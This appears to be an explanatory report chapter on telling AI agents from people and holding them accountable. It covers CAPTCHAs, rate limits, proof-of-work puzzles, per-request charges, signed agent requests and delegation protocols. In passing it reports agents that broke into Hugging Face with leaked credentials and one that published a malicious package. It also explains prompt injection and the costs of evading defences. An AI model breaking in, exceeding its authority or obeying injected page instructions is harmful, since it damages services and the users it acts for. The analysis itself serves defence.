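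Xu and colleagues proposed aCAPTCHA in March 2026 to keep out people and simple scripts. It tests whether a visitor can take actions, reason about ordinary language and remember information from one step to the next. The server describes a situation in words, and the visitor has to contact a series of web addresses in the right order, using what it learned at each. An ordinary script can act and remember, but it fails because it can't reason. Programs that only pass text to a language model also fail, because they can't act.

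A person has all three abilities, so only a time limit, $\tau$, can exclude people. The designers choose it to lie well between the time an AI system needs and the time a person needs:

$$T_{\text{AI}} \ll \tau \ll T_{\text{human}}$$

The evidence is preliminary because Xu and colleagues tested real agents but estimated human performance from a model of reading and reaction speeds. Even if the estimate is right, passing shows only that an agent took the test. The agent's owner can still tell it what to write afterwards, much as an agent can use an account after its owner has solved the CAPTCHA.

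Xu and Li (2026) address a different problem in *Proof-of-Agentness*. Scripts can flood a service built for agents with junk at almost no cost. Their proposal, published in October, requires evidence that a language model took part in the interaction. The server fills a written template with random facts and adds a question about them. It can compute the answer from those facts, but the visitor has to understand the text to find it.

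Eight language models answered 96.5 percent of such questions correctly across 100 challenges, using 1,647 extra tokens on average. Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents without a challenge. They recorded 720 visits to shopping pages by 12 people and several kinds of bot and agent. Four classifiers distinguished people, bots and agents with an average accuracy of 95.8 percent. The sample included few people and programs, so real traffic would probably be harder to classify.

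Rogue agents would pass either test as easily as any others, so neither is a defence against them. *Proof-of-Agentness* works more like a small charge. At a dollar per million tokens, one challenge costs an agent less than a fifth of a cent, but a million junk requests would cost the sender about $1,650.

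## Do rate limits, computing puzzles and charges slow agents down?

A CAPTCHA tests what a visitor can do, so it gets weaker as agents become more capable. Rate limits, computing puzzles and charges apply to every visitor, without trying to tell people from programs. They cap the number of requests or make each one take computing time or money, on the assumption that an unwanted program needs far more requests than a person does. That is usually true of a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk, but not of an agent that opens one account and publishes one malicious package. Most of the available measurements come from scrapers, so they are better evidence about large volumes of requests than about agents.

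### What a rate limit counts

To enforce a rate limit, a server counts each visitor's requests. If the cap is 60 requests a minute, the server answers the first 60, refuses the rest and restarts the count when the next minute begins. This takes little computing power and requires no judgement about motives. But the server has to decide what counts as one visitor, and the limit works less well when it gets that wrong.

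Rate limits usually count requests by IP address, because every request comes with one and nobody has to sign up. But addresses don't correspond well to people. Many customers of a privacy service may share one address, so in Cloudflare's example, a site that allows each client ten requests a second might allow 100 from an address that looks shared.

One operator can also spread requests across many addresses. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) describes a day in April when a database of American philanthropists received 3.6 million requests from 361,844 addresses, or about ten from each. A daily cap per address low enough to stop that traffic would also have blocked anyone trying to read more than ten pages.

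Nearly all of those addresses were in China, so the owner blocked the whole country, and later Vietnam and Singapore. The blocks were tolerable for a site that gets 96 percent of its search traffic from the United States. Blocking foreign countries would not have helped the University of North Carolina's library. UNC Libraries' *Library IT vs. the AI bots* reports that automated searches came from all over the United States, through ordinary internet providers such as AT&T and Verizon, and that each one looked like a normal search.

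Counting accounts is more reliable but works only where people log in. Duke University Libraries temporarily block an account that downloads more than 500 megabytes of licensed material in half an hour. A site can also try to count devices by recognising details of the browser, which can change, or by requiring the manufacturer to vouch for the hardware, which shuts out older machines. An API would naturally count by credential, such as a key issued to a piece of software. Ten agents that share a key then share its limit, but their operator can get around this if extra keys are easy to obtain.

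### The price of a new identity

The cost of a Sybil attack on a rate limit is easy to work out. Suppose a service allows $L$ requests per identity, whether that is an account, an address or a key, and each new identity costs $c$. An operator who wants to make $N$ requests needs $N/L$ identities, rounded up, so the total cost is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{N}{L} \cdot c$$

If a site limits each identity to 1,000 requests, making a million requests takes 1,000 identities. Those identities cost $5,000 in total at $5 each, but $50 at 5 cents each, and $50 would deter almost nobody with a commercial reason to copy the site.

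Real prices are often closer to the lower figure, or below it. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) lists commercial services that solve CAPTCHAs for between 10 cents and $5 per thousand. If a new account requires only a CAPTCHA, the identity costs at most half a cent and the million requests cost at most $5. *COGNITION* (2025) estimates that using an AI model costs less than 10 cents per success on the types of CAPTCHA that models solve reliably, and ten to a hundred times as much on six harder types.

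The service can make the flood more expensive by lowering the limit $L$ or raising the price of an identity $c$. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 makes the flood ten times as expensive and inconveniences only heavy users, while raising the price of an identity burdens everyone who signs up, including someone who will make a single request. Proof of personhood takes the identity approach furthest, since it aims to stop anyone from getting a second identity at any price.

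The formula also assumes that the operator can't reuse an identity once it reaches the limit. If the limit resets every day and the service never closes the accounts, an operator who can wait ten days needs only 100 accounts, and the cost falls from $5,000 to $500. Closing abusive accounts quickly therefore matters as much as the limit.

### Limits without names

To limit a visitor, a service has to recognise them when they return, which tends to conflict with anonymity. Cloudflare describes the problem as a trilemma: "decentralized, anonymous, accountable — pick two". Decentralised means that no central body decides who may take part, and accountable means that visitors can't escape the consequences of bad behaviour by starting afresh (a high $c$ in the formula).

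The web is decentralised and anonymous by default, so a blocked client can return under a new name without damage to its reputation. Logging in through an account with another company adds accountability, but the visitor has to register and reveal its activity to that company. Access that is both anonymous and accountable would probably need somebody to make and enforce rules. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that gives visitors both anonymity and accountability. The closest precedent it offers is the certificate system for websites, in which server operators are accountable under common policies.

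Privacy Pass is meant to ease the conflict. An attester first checks the visitor, for example with a CAPTCHA. An issuer that trusts the attester then signs a batch of tokens without seeing their serial numbers, and the visitor's browser stores them. When the visitor reaches a website, the browser sends a token and the site checks the signature. The token shows that somebody passed the check, but neither the site nor the issuer can use it to identify the visitor. Cloudflare has supported these tokens since 2019 and handles billions a day, mainly for privacy relay services.

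Rate-limiting tokens can't be cancelled once a client has them, so a client that receives 100 and starts to misbehave on its second visit can still use the other 98. Cloudflare is helping to develop two successors, Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials (ARC) and Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT).

| Scheme | Who issues | What the visitor holds | What the website checks | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
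| Privacy Pass | An issuer that relies on an attester's check | A batch of single-use tokens | That a trusted issuer signed the token | Cancel unused tokens, or tell the site how good an issuer's checks are |
| ARC | An issuer, once | One credential that works a set number of times | That the visitor is still within the limit | Single out one visitor for an early cut-off |
| ACT | Typically the website itself | Anonymous credit that reflects past visits | That the visitor has credit left | Give newcomers a history, or hide a visitor whose address or cookies give them away |

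Of the three schemes, ACT comes closest to making anonymous visitors accountable, because a site can refuse to renew a misbehaving visitor's credit. But none of the three changes the Sybil formula. If the initial check is a CAPTCHA that costs half a cent to pass, an operator can collect anonymous credentials as cheaply as it could open accounts. The schemes mainly improve privacy for honest visitors, who no longer have to let a site track them to gain access.

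### Anubis and proof of work

A site can also make a visitor's computer do some computation before sending the page, which is called proof of work. The best-known example is Anubis, a free program that the developer Xe Iaso released in January 2025. It had almost 200,000 downloads when 404 Media published *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*, which names GNOME, FFmpeg and UNESCO among its users. In an interview with Open Source Security (2026), Iaso said Anubis is "mostly doing rate limiting".

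Anubis sits in front of a website and sends suspicious visitors a string of characters. The visitor's browser adds a number to the string and computes its SHA-256 hash, a 64-digit value that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The browser tries one number after another until the hash begins with enough zeros. Each digit has 16 possible values, so the default difficulty of four zeros takes 65,536 attempts on average, and each extra zero multiplies the work by 16. The site can check the answer with a single calculation, and then gives the browser a cookie that by default admits it for a week.

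Computing puzzles can greatly reduce the load that scrapers put on a server. In *Anubis*, Tumbleson (2026) describes a hobby site with statistics for a video game, where traffic rose from 50,000 requests a day to more than 4 million. In about six hours, the Anubis software challenged roughly 468,000 requests, and visitors solved 1,479 of the challenges, or 0.3 percent. Visitors who solved one waited 367 milliseconds on average. The server had been failing under the load but was soon almost idle.

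Libraries and publishers report similar results. Duke's catalogue normally gets about one request a second from people, but it was receiving more than 40 a second when it stopped working. After the library introduced Anubis, its sites became much faster. In the forum discussion *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, a user from the publishing services Journal.fi and Edition.fi reports that traffic fell by 60 to 70 percent and that no blocked readers complained. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since a reader who can't open a journal may go elsewhere.

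Most of the 99.7 percent of requests that went no further on Tumbleson's site probably came from programs that never tried the puzzle, since a third of a second of computing can't have been too much for them. Iaso explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that the most common scrapers can't run JavaScript, the code in a web page that a browser executes, and Duke gives the same reason for Anubis's success. So Anubis has worked mainly by testing whether a visitor has a proper browser, which many AI agents have.

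Between January and May, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*) set up websites with different defences, including Anubis alone and combined with a CAPTCHA and other filters, and asked six web agents to fill in a form on each. Some agents got past every defence, but details of the connection and browser still distinguished all six from people. This supports the plan in Techaro's *Making sure you're not a bot!*, the notice Anubis shows visitors, which calls Anubis's puzzle a placeholder until its developers get better at recognising automated browsers.

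### Can a site make the puzzle expensive enough?

The notice also argues that the work is negligible for one reader but adds up for a scraper. In *Anubis*, the security researcher Ormandy calculated the total for a scraper. A virtual machine from Google's free tier could try about two million numbers a second, enough to solve 32 default puzzles in that time. Ormandy took the project's 11,508 GitHub stars as a rough count of the sites using Anubis. The free machine could get a week's access to all of them in six minutes.

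Even if a scraper discarded its cookies and had to solve the puzzle for every request, each day's 4 million requests to Tumbleson's site would need about 35 hours of computing on Ormandy's free machine, so two such machines could keep up.

*NGCaptcha* (2025), which combines a computing puzzle with a picture test, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. The puzzle takes a browser one or two seconds to solve. The paper estimates that 100,000 solutions would take several days of computing, and claims that this disrupts the economics of large attacks. But renting an ordinary processor costs a few cents an hour, so several days of computing cost only a few dollars.

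Scrapers have adapted as well. Andy (2025), in *Anubis for Debian Server?*, cited August 2025 news that some had learned to solve Anubis puzzles. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of the site that hosts the Linux source code, later found evidence that bots were solving puzzles at difficulty five, and wrote that at difficulty six the site was usable only for extremely patient people.

A site can't just keep adding zeros, because the wait becomes intolerable for some visitors with slow devices well before the computing cost matters to a company with a data centre. At difficulty six, the puzzle takes nearly 17 million attempts on average, which Ormandy's free machine could make in eight seconds. One person who replied to Ryabitsev-Prime had once waited more than three minutes on a laptop, though that is a single anecdote and the time also depends on luck. In 15 measurements by the website dnsdoh.art,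 an ordinary computing puzzle took a median of 19 seconds and a maximum of 64. semiquaver, an anonymous forum user, estimated that a $5,000 cryptocurrency-mining machine hashes about a million times faster than an iPhone, and argued that proof of work therefore can't keep bots out for long without ruining the site for people.

In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, Iaso announced in September 2026 that the next version of Anubis will offer a memory-hard puzzle, in which every attempt needs its own block of memory. A graphics processor can run thousands of ordinary attempts at once, but it soon runs out of memory for these. This should narrow the gap in solving speed between a phone and a server farm, but it won't close it, because an operator can rent a machine with more memory than any phone has.

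Each calculation in Cloudflare's puzzle for temporary accounts starts from the result of the last, so extra processors can't speed up a single solution. They can still solve many puzzles at once.

### Puzzles that use up tokens

Running a large language model takes far more computation than computing a hash, so *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* proposes puzzles that force an agent to use tokens. Each puzzle hides a word and gives a clue for every letter, with clues drawn from fields such as chemistry or art history. The solver answers each clue and takes the first letter of the answer, so a clue about the ancient epic of the siege of Troy gives an "I" for *Iliad*. Because the letters must form an English word, a model that makes a mistake can notice and go back, which uses more tokens. The site prepares the puzzles in advance with its own language model and checks an answer by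 comparing two strings.

The experiment compared the number of tokens a model needed to solve the hardest puzzles with the number needed to write them. For models that reason before answering, the ratio averaged 6.4 to 1. The largest was 9.2 to 1, when DeepSeek R1 used about 46,000 tokens on puzzles that OpenAI's o3-mini had used about 4,900 to generate. For models that don't reason first, the ratio averaged 5.2 to 1.

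These ratios are much smaller than Anubis's, where the visitor makes 65,536 calculations for each one the site makes to check the answer. But the reasoning gate's work is expensive enough to matter. At a dollar per million tokens, 46,000 tokens cost 4.6 cents, so a million passes would cost $46,000.

But the site pays about half a cent for every new puzzle. A visitor could request a million puzzles and answer none, which would cost the site $4,900 and the visitor almost nothing. The site could reuse puzzles, but then agents could remember the answers. The ratios also count tokens, not money, and token prices vary a lot between models. If an operator's model costs a tenth as much per token as the site's, solving the puzzle becomes cheaper than writing it. According to the paper, generation still costs more than it should, which reduces the incentive to use the gates widely.

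Reasoning gates delay agents only briefly. Browser agents got through in all ten attempts, taking two and a half to five minutes, and agents connected through MCP took 30 seconds or less. Only two out of ten people got through the same puzzles without internet access and six with it, after about 11 minutes on average. A site that used reasoning gates would need another entrance for people, such as a login, which agents would also try.

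### A price on every request

The most direct measure is to charge for each request, and an agent can pay automatically through the x402 payment protocol. Under pay-per-crawl, a site's owner sets a price per page for crawlers and refuses those that don't pay. Unlike a puzzle, which wastes electricity, a charge gives the site money to cover the cost of serving the page.

At a tenth of a cent per request, a person who opens 200 pages pays 20 cents, and the operator of an agent that makes a million requests pays $1,000. The operator would also pay $1,000 under a limit of 1,000 requests per identity if each identity cost a dollar. But unlike the limit, a charge per request can't be weakened by a Sybil attack, in which the operator splits the requests among many accounts, because every request costs the same whoever makes it. This holds only if the site gives new accounts no free allowance. Computing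 puzzles and reasoning gates resist Sybil attacks in the same way if the site demands a new solution for every request.

Few people would agree to pay even the 20 cents. Someone who opened 200 pages every day would pay only about $6 a month, but they would need a way to pay on every site they visited. Payment companies usually add a fixed fee to each card transaction, which could exceed a 20-cent payment. People also can't tell whether a page is worth paying for until they have read it, and many would go to a free site instead. A library or public agency could hardly charge its readers at all.

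Agent operators have fewer reasons to object. In the experiment with imitation shops, a cheap model spent about 8 cents on a task when it used ordinary web pages. The charge would add 2 cents to a task that involved 20 pages. The operator already pays for every token, and the software can pay the charge without interrupting anyone.

Companies that run large crawlers would notice the expense. PatronView's owner found that Amazon's AI search crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day and had never sent the site a visitor. At a tenth of a cent a page, Amazon would owe $117 a day, or about $43,000 a year. It might well decide that a list of museum donors isn't worth that much and stop crawling, which would at least reduce the load on the server.

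If a site charges only agents and lets people read for free, it has to tell them apart. It would charge crawlers that give their real names but miss scrapers posing as a person's browser. Charging everyone avoids this problem but loses most human readers. Charges therefore suit APIs and MCP servers, which few people use directly, much better than public web pages.

### A million requests or ten

How well these measures work depends on how many requests the agent needs. The table compares a flood of a million requests with ten requests from a single agent, which might be enough to open an account and publish something harmful. It assumes that every request requires solving a new puzzle, which is the worst case for the agent.

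| Measure | A million requests | Ten requests |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 1,000 per identity, identities at 5 cents | $50 | 5 cents |
| Limit of 1,000 per identity, identities at $5 | $5,000 | $5 |
| Anubis at its default difficulty | Nine hours on a free virtual machine | A third of a second |
| Reasoning gate at 4.6 cents | $46,000 | 46 cents |
| Charge of a tenth of a cent | $1,000 | 1 cent |

Most of these measures can be made strong enough to hinder a flood of automated activity, and even light computing puzzles have relieved real websites because so many scrapers don't bother to solve them. For a single agent, only the price of an identity is much of an obstacle, and mainly if the agent has no money. The Mythos 5 agent that published a malicious package could not pay for a phone number, so a $5 account would probably have been out of its reach. The self-funding agent from the earlier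 break-even example, which saves $6 a day, could buy the account with a day's savings.

A site could instead charge only for consequential actions. For example, it might leave reading free but take a $20 deposit before a new account can publish, and return the money after a month without complaints. An agent with $100 could have only five new accounts at a time and would lose $20 whenever the site caught one. Honest users would get their money back, but the deposit would still deter some honest newcomers, especially those who publish free software without pay.

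Rate limits are more useful against runaway agents than the table suggests, because an agent stuck in a loop usually has no reason to look for a second identity. Duke's librarians suspect that some of the crawling they see is accidental, since their catalogue generates practically endless links for a program to follow. A limit on each address or key would stop such a program without affecting other users. Limits can also apply to something more relevant than the number of requests, such as the dollars spent, which Stripe caps.

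## Can agents be made to show whom they act for?

Limits and charges work the same way whoever sends a request, so a site can't learn from them who is responsible for an agent. Agent identity schemes are meant to provide that information, but they differ widely in whose identity they establish.

Suppose an agent asks an airline to move its user's flight to Friday. The airline might want to know:

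- which company runs the agent, so that it has somebody to complain to
- which particular agent sent the request, since the company may run millions
- which customer the agent is acting for
- whether that customer allowed the agent to change the booking or only to look at it

A customer's login doesn't show whose agent is using it or what the customer has authorized the agent to do. For example, a customer who asked for a departure time hasn't agreed to a new flight.

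### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare announced in May 2025, identifies the company running the agent. This operator creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own domain. Whenever the agent sends a request, the operator's software uses the private key to sign parts of it, normally including the destination site's name and the signature's expiry time. The site looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature.

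The check fails if someone has altered a signed part of the request or used a different key. The signature covers the site's name, so one made for the airline won't work at a bank. The expiry time limits how long an eavesdropper could reuse it at the airline.

A successful check proves that someone holding the private key signed the request. If the operator has kept its key secret, the airline can be confident that the request came through the operator's systems. The airline still doesn't know which customer started the agent, what the customer asked for or which model is running.

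Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents to use, says Web Bot Auth will let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents, but the signature adds no evidence about intentions. A signed request passes the check whether the agent is ordering a pizza or trying to steal a password.

The signature doesn't show that the operator is respectable, either. Anyone with a domain name can publish a key, including an ownerless agent that has bought its own domain. A site would then know only that today's visitor holds the same key as last week's, but it could still use that to keep a record of how the key's holder behaves.

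How much a signature identifies also depends on how the operator divides its keys. Lee's *The age of agents* gives two Cloudflare services as an example. Browser Rendering is a cloud browser that any customer can direct, while URL Scanner is one application that uses Browser Rendering to inspect links. URL Scanner has its own signature, so a site can distinguish it from other traffic from the same browsers.

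### Who signs, and how far the standards have got

In August 2025 Cloudflare created a category called signed agents. To qualify, an agent must generally take directions from an end user, its platform must sign its requests, and it must comply with Cloudflare's policy. Lee lists the first members as ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Google and Amazon Web Services now sign requests from their platforms too.

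Most of these run browsers on their own servers, where they can keep a private key secret. An agent that runs on its user's computer is harder to include, because anyone with a copy of the program could extract a key shipped with it.

Web Bot Auth uses a method of signing web requests that became an internet standard in 2024. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains such standards, set up a working group in 2025 to standardise how bots use the method.

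Standards for showing what a user has authorised are less advanced. *AIP* (IETF, 2026), *PACT* (IETF, 2026) and *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) all propose ways to do this, but they are drafts, which anyone may submit and which carry no endorsement. *PACT* lists several other submissions that overlap with it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software agents in February 2026 and asked for comments. The paper proposes a project, so companies have nothing to comply with yet.

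### Lending an agent part of a user's authority

Delegation means that a user gives an agent permission to do certain things on their behalf and can take it back. Chan and colleagues treat the link between an agent and a legal person as one of several separate tools, along with certificates about how an agent behaves and an identifier for each running agent. A service could then accept an agent based on its certificates, even without knowing who its user is.

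*AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone who deals with an agent must be able to verify who delegated authority to it. The design extends OAuth, the standard for limited access described earlier, and a related login standard. It uses three tokens. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do.

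In the airline's case, the delegation token might allow the agent to change one booking, spend up to $50 and act until Friday. The airline would check the signatures and refuse any request outside those limits. The user could end the agent's authority by cancelling the token, and would keep the same account and password. If the user had shared the password instead, they would have to change it to stop the agent.

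The hard part is turning what a user wants into rules that a computer can check. "Get me home by Friday as cheaply as possible" might require a change of flight, a refund or a train ticket. If the permission is too narrow, the agent has to keep asking the user for approval, while one that is too broad protects the user little more than handing over a password would.

An agent can also misuse valid authority. The Decentralized Identity Foundation explains this with a classic computing problem called the confused deputy. Alice asks Bob to compile a program and save the result in a file she chooses, and she chooses the log of billing records. Alice has no right to change that log, but Bob does, so he overwrites it, even though every permission involved is valid. The foundation concludes that besides supporting delegation, a system has to keep track of whose permission applies to which file.

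AI agents are prone to a version of this called prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions on a web page as if they came from its user. The agent's signature and delegation token would both still be valid. IETF's *AIP* draft treats preventing such attacks as out of scope and only limits how long they last, by letting someone revoke a compromised agent immediately.

### A common sign-in for personal agents

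The largest attempt to put delegation into practice began on 6 October 2026, when Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy. Their partners include Walmart, Stripe and Shopify. According to the protocol's website, a company can currently either block an agent or let it sign in as the user with all the user's powers.

Under Poppy, a company publishes a file listing what agents may do on its site and how they can sign in. An agent can begin as a guest. A hotel might let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user has signed in, and require the user's approval for a booking. The user signs in on the hotel's own page and chooses what to permit. Either the user or the hotel can withdraw that access. The hotel also decides which agents to admit.

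Poppy's permissions quickly became more detailed. In October, *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md, noted that users could choose only between read-only and write access. Version 1.0 followed, five weeks after the first draft. According to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), its example file lets a shop set separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders and accessing saved addresses. The shop can also mark a permission as allowing irreversible changes.

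Poppy has more than 100 partners, every Shopify shop is supposed to publish the file automatically, and Meta's agent Muse looks for it on every site it visits. But when PyTorchKR checked three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, all four had files in version 0.4, which isn't compatible with the new version, 1.0. An agent built only for 1.0 couldn't have used any of them.

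Signed approvals and payments tied to an approval, which are among the most important features for accountability, are also still on Poppy's roadmap. Without a signed approval, a shop facing a disputed order has to rely on its own records and the agent's. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes an early implementation in which the company proposes an exact action and the user approves that version of it. If an airline then changed the fare, for example, the user would have to approve again.

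A delegation scheme also depends on the security of each company's login. Turkish Airlines lets agents retrieve a booking with the reservation number and a surname, so anyone who has those two details could ask an agent to retrieve it.

Poppy also has a competitor in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, reports that Stripe, Shopify and Microsoft had already joined it. If neither standard prevails, companies may have to support both or leave some agents to click through their web pages.

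### One abusive user among thousands

A signature creates a new problem for sites when thousands of people use the same agent service. If one user abuses a site and the site blocks the service, it also shuts out the users Cloudflare calls "honest ones who just want to order pizza".

Cloudflare addressed this in November 2026 with a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without affecting the others. The name implies that the site receives a hash of the account's identifier rather than the identifier itself. That would let the site recognise a returning user without knowing their name. However, a banned user could open another account with the agent service, so the ban's effectiveness depends on how well that service's sign-up process prevents this.

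Cloudflare makes the wider argument in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), which Rijo (2026) summarises in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Cloudflare lists 14 problems that agents cause for websites, such as disputed purchases, and sets out a four-level scale of user identity. Its main principle is that an agent between a user and a site shouldn't weaken their business relationship or anyone's responsibility for security. Cloudflare also announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take these ideas to standards bodies, but didn't name the members.

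The principle is sensible within limits. If a shop can ban a customer for being rude in person, it should be able to ban that customer's agent too. But a site doesn't normally learn the legal name of someone who visits it directly, so the principle can't justify demanding the legal name of someone who sends an agent.

Cloudflare has a financial interest in such identities, because it sells site owners the controls they make possible. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) offers site owners tools to see who is visiting, decide who gets in and charge for access. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced controls for personal agents the day before the position paper appeared. One control Rijo describes lets a site block certain agents only on pages with advertising, which protects revenue rather than safety.

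### Agents with nobody to name

These schemes assume that an agent has a user or a company behind it. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, wants a system that would also cover agents with no owner. Every agent would have a unique and permanent identifier, like a Social Security number. Most identifiers would lead to a human user, but if an agent had no user, its identifier would refer to the agent itself.

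An ownerless agent that committed crimes would be blacklisted from the legitimate economy and have its assets frozen, while those that obeyed the law could keep trading. Ball opposes a complete ban because it would leave ownerless agents with no legal way to pay for their computing, so only those that lived by crime would survive. He compares this to the War on Drugs. He would still restrict what ownerless agents can do in the physical world. For example, an agent might be allowed to operate a bulldozer only if a responsible human was behind it.

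Limiting each agent to one number is harder than issuing one Social Security number to each child, because an agent can start a copy of itself in minutes. If the copy gets a new number, blacklisting the original achieves very little. This is the Sybil problem again, so a new number would have to be expensive or hard to get.

Ball suggests that the identifier could instead belong to the model or model family. If ownerless agents running one model committed enough crimes, all ownerless agents running that model would be blacklisted. Copying itself would no longer help an agent evade the blacklist, but agents that had done nothing wrong would also lose access. Someone would also have to verify which model an agent was running, which is difficult if its operator has modified an open-weight model.

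Ball says that human users would also need unique identifiers, because otherwise agents could not be reliably traced back to anyone. He wants to preserve anonymous speech, so a social media account could show that a real person had opened it without showing who (the next section covers such proofs). He would not allow anonymous accounts for large-scale computing or anonymous orders for synthetic DNA. For cloud companies, the rule on accounts amounts to the customer checks discussed earlier.

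Ball says nobody is close to building such a system. He thinks an attempt led by the US government would probably fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes, and suggests that a startup or non-profit might do better with government as a partner. Freezing assets may be the most practical part in the meantime, since the issuers of some stablecoins can already do it and need only a wallet address, not a universal identifier.

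### What if a rogue agent doesn't sign?

One objection is that a rogue agent will leave its requests unsigned or use someone else's credentials. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did use other people's accounts.

An agent often doesn't decide whether to sign its requests. On a cloud browser platform, the platform's software signs the agent's requests, whatever the agent is trying to do. This helps with a runaway agent on a mainstream service, because a site that sees it repeating the same order could tell the operator, who can stop it. Signing doesn't help once an agent sends its traffic by another route, as the agents in the Hugging Face case did.

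For those agents, identity makes a difference only if unsigned visitors get less access. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a site each day and 990 of them sign, so the site's staff can concentrate on the other ten. If those ten pass for ordinary browsers, they are hidden among perhaps 50,000 human visitors, who don't sign either. The site can't turn away everyone without a signature, so it still has to guess which visitors are agents from mouse movements and connection details.

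Signatures, like charges, suit APIs and MCP servers better than public pages. A website owner could let anyone read but require a signed agent or a logged-in person before accepting a new package or opening an account. A rogue agent would then have to get credentials, which takes time and may expose it.

The other half of the objection concerns stolen credentials, which are less useful if they expire quickly. The Hugging Face agents found working logins in a public dataset, but a token that lasted only an hour would almost certainly have expired before they found it. Poppy uses short-lived tokens for each session, although the underlying permission lasts until the user or the company revokes it.

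A service can also tie a token to a private key that stays with the agent. Charles's software must prove that it has the key each time it makes a request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This protection fails if the thief has taken over the agent's computer or if the agent itself misbehaves. Someone then has to notice the problem and cancel the credentials. Being able to revoke access within a second would not have helped during the week OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own test.

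Sites also need grounds for withdrawing trust from agents that do sign. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) acknowledges that identity alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The company now continually checks whether the bots on its approved list obey robots.txt and slow down when a server signals that they have sent too many requests. This makes a signature more valuable because an operator that signs has a reputation to lose, unless its agent can create a new key at any time.

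### Does everyone end up identified?

If an agent gave every company the same identifier for a user, the companies could combine their records on that person. A pharmacy, a newspaper and an airline, for example, could work out together that one person had visited all three. They wouldn't need the person's name to do this, though any one of them could supply it.

Good design can prevent much of this. In Charles's implementation of Poppy, each company receives a different identifier for the same user, so the airline can recognise a returning customer but can't match its records with the pharmacy's. Anonymous credentials, described in the previous section, can reveal even less.

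Separate identifiers and anonymous credentials limit what websites can learn about an agent's user, but the agent's operator can still see everything the user does through it. A company whose agent books someone's flights, reads their mail and orders their medicine knows more about them than any of the sites the agent visits.

There is also a risk that sites will ask visitors to prove more once asking is easy. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare warns that a system built to prove that someone has solved a CAPTCHA could later be used to prove that they own an approved device, which would exclude people with older or unusual ones. It still favours building such proofs. Users can at least see what a site is asking them to prove, whereas sites that identify visitors by the details of their browsers do so without asking. Cloudflare also expects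 that sites with no better way to manage agents will start requiring an account before showing any content.

That is a fair argument for anonymous proofs over covert tracking, but not for using either on every page. A site can avoid most of the loss of privacy by asking for proof only when an agent tries to publish, pay or open an account, which is when knowing who is responsible is most useful.

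### Who decides which agents count as trusted?

Any site can check a signature, but few site owners have time to judge hundreds of agent companies, so most will rely on somebody else's list. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare's list is centralised. To be listed, an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes it if that traffic drops off. The article calls this both quality control for paying customers and gatekeeping for the wider web.

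The traffic requirement is the hardest part to defend on safety grounds. A student whose agent makes 20 requests a day poses less risk than a company whose agents make 20 million, but the company is far more likely to qualify.

Galilee and colleagues reply that Cloudflare is "one option, not the whole stack", because it builds on open standards that anyone can implement and site owners can choose their own identity providers. This answers the complaint about the technology, since nobody needs Cloudflare's permission to sign a request or check a signature, but it is less convincing about the list. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, writes of Poppy that most customers accept the recommended defaults, so the default becomes the standard. If Cloudflare's default settings admit listed agents and challenge the rest, an agent missing from the list will have trouble on a large part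 of the web, even if the standard is open.

Neely suggests that businesses ask who sets the default terms, whether that party can change them without notice, and whether an uncertified agent can still reach their business. Regulators could ask the same questions of Cloudflare and of Poppy's founders, several of which run agents or sell to the companies that receive agents. Meta, for example, helps write the rules that both its own agent, Muse, and competing agents will have to follow.

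Some safeguards would have few drawbacks. The keeper of a list could publish its criteria, give reasons when it refuses or removes an agent, and hear appeals. It could drop the traffic requirement for agents that only want modest access. Sites could also let in unlisted agents with a low rate limit and no permission to publish, so that newcomers can build up a record. That would let some unwanted agents read public pages, which they can usually do already.

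## Should some actions require proof of a human?

Signatures and delegation tokens tie an agent to a company or an account, but one operator can open many accounts. Proof of personhood is supposed to tie each account to a real human. People often conflate three claims when discussing it: that an account belongs to a real person, that this person has no other account, and that a person is approving this particular action now.

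Suppose a student called Ana proves to a code repository that she is a real person, opens her only account there and gives the login to an agent. For six months the agent writes and publishes software while Ana never looks at it. It is still true that she is a real person and has only one account, although the agent has done all the work.

The claims also address different problems. Proof of the first keeps out accounts with no person behind them, and proof of the second limits how much influence one person can have by pretending to be many. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 US government consultation on net neutrality that received nearly 18 million comments from bots. Only proof of the third gives somebody a chance to stop a runaway agent before it acts.

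### One credential per person

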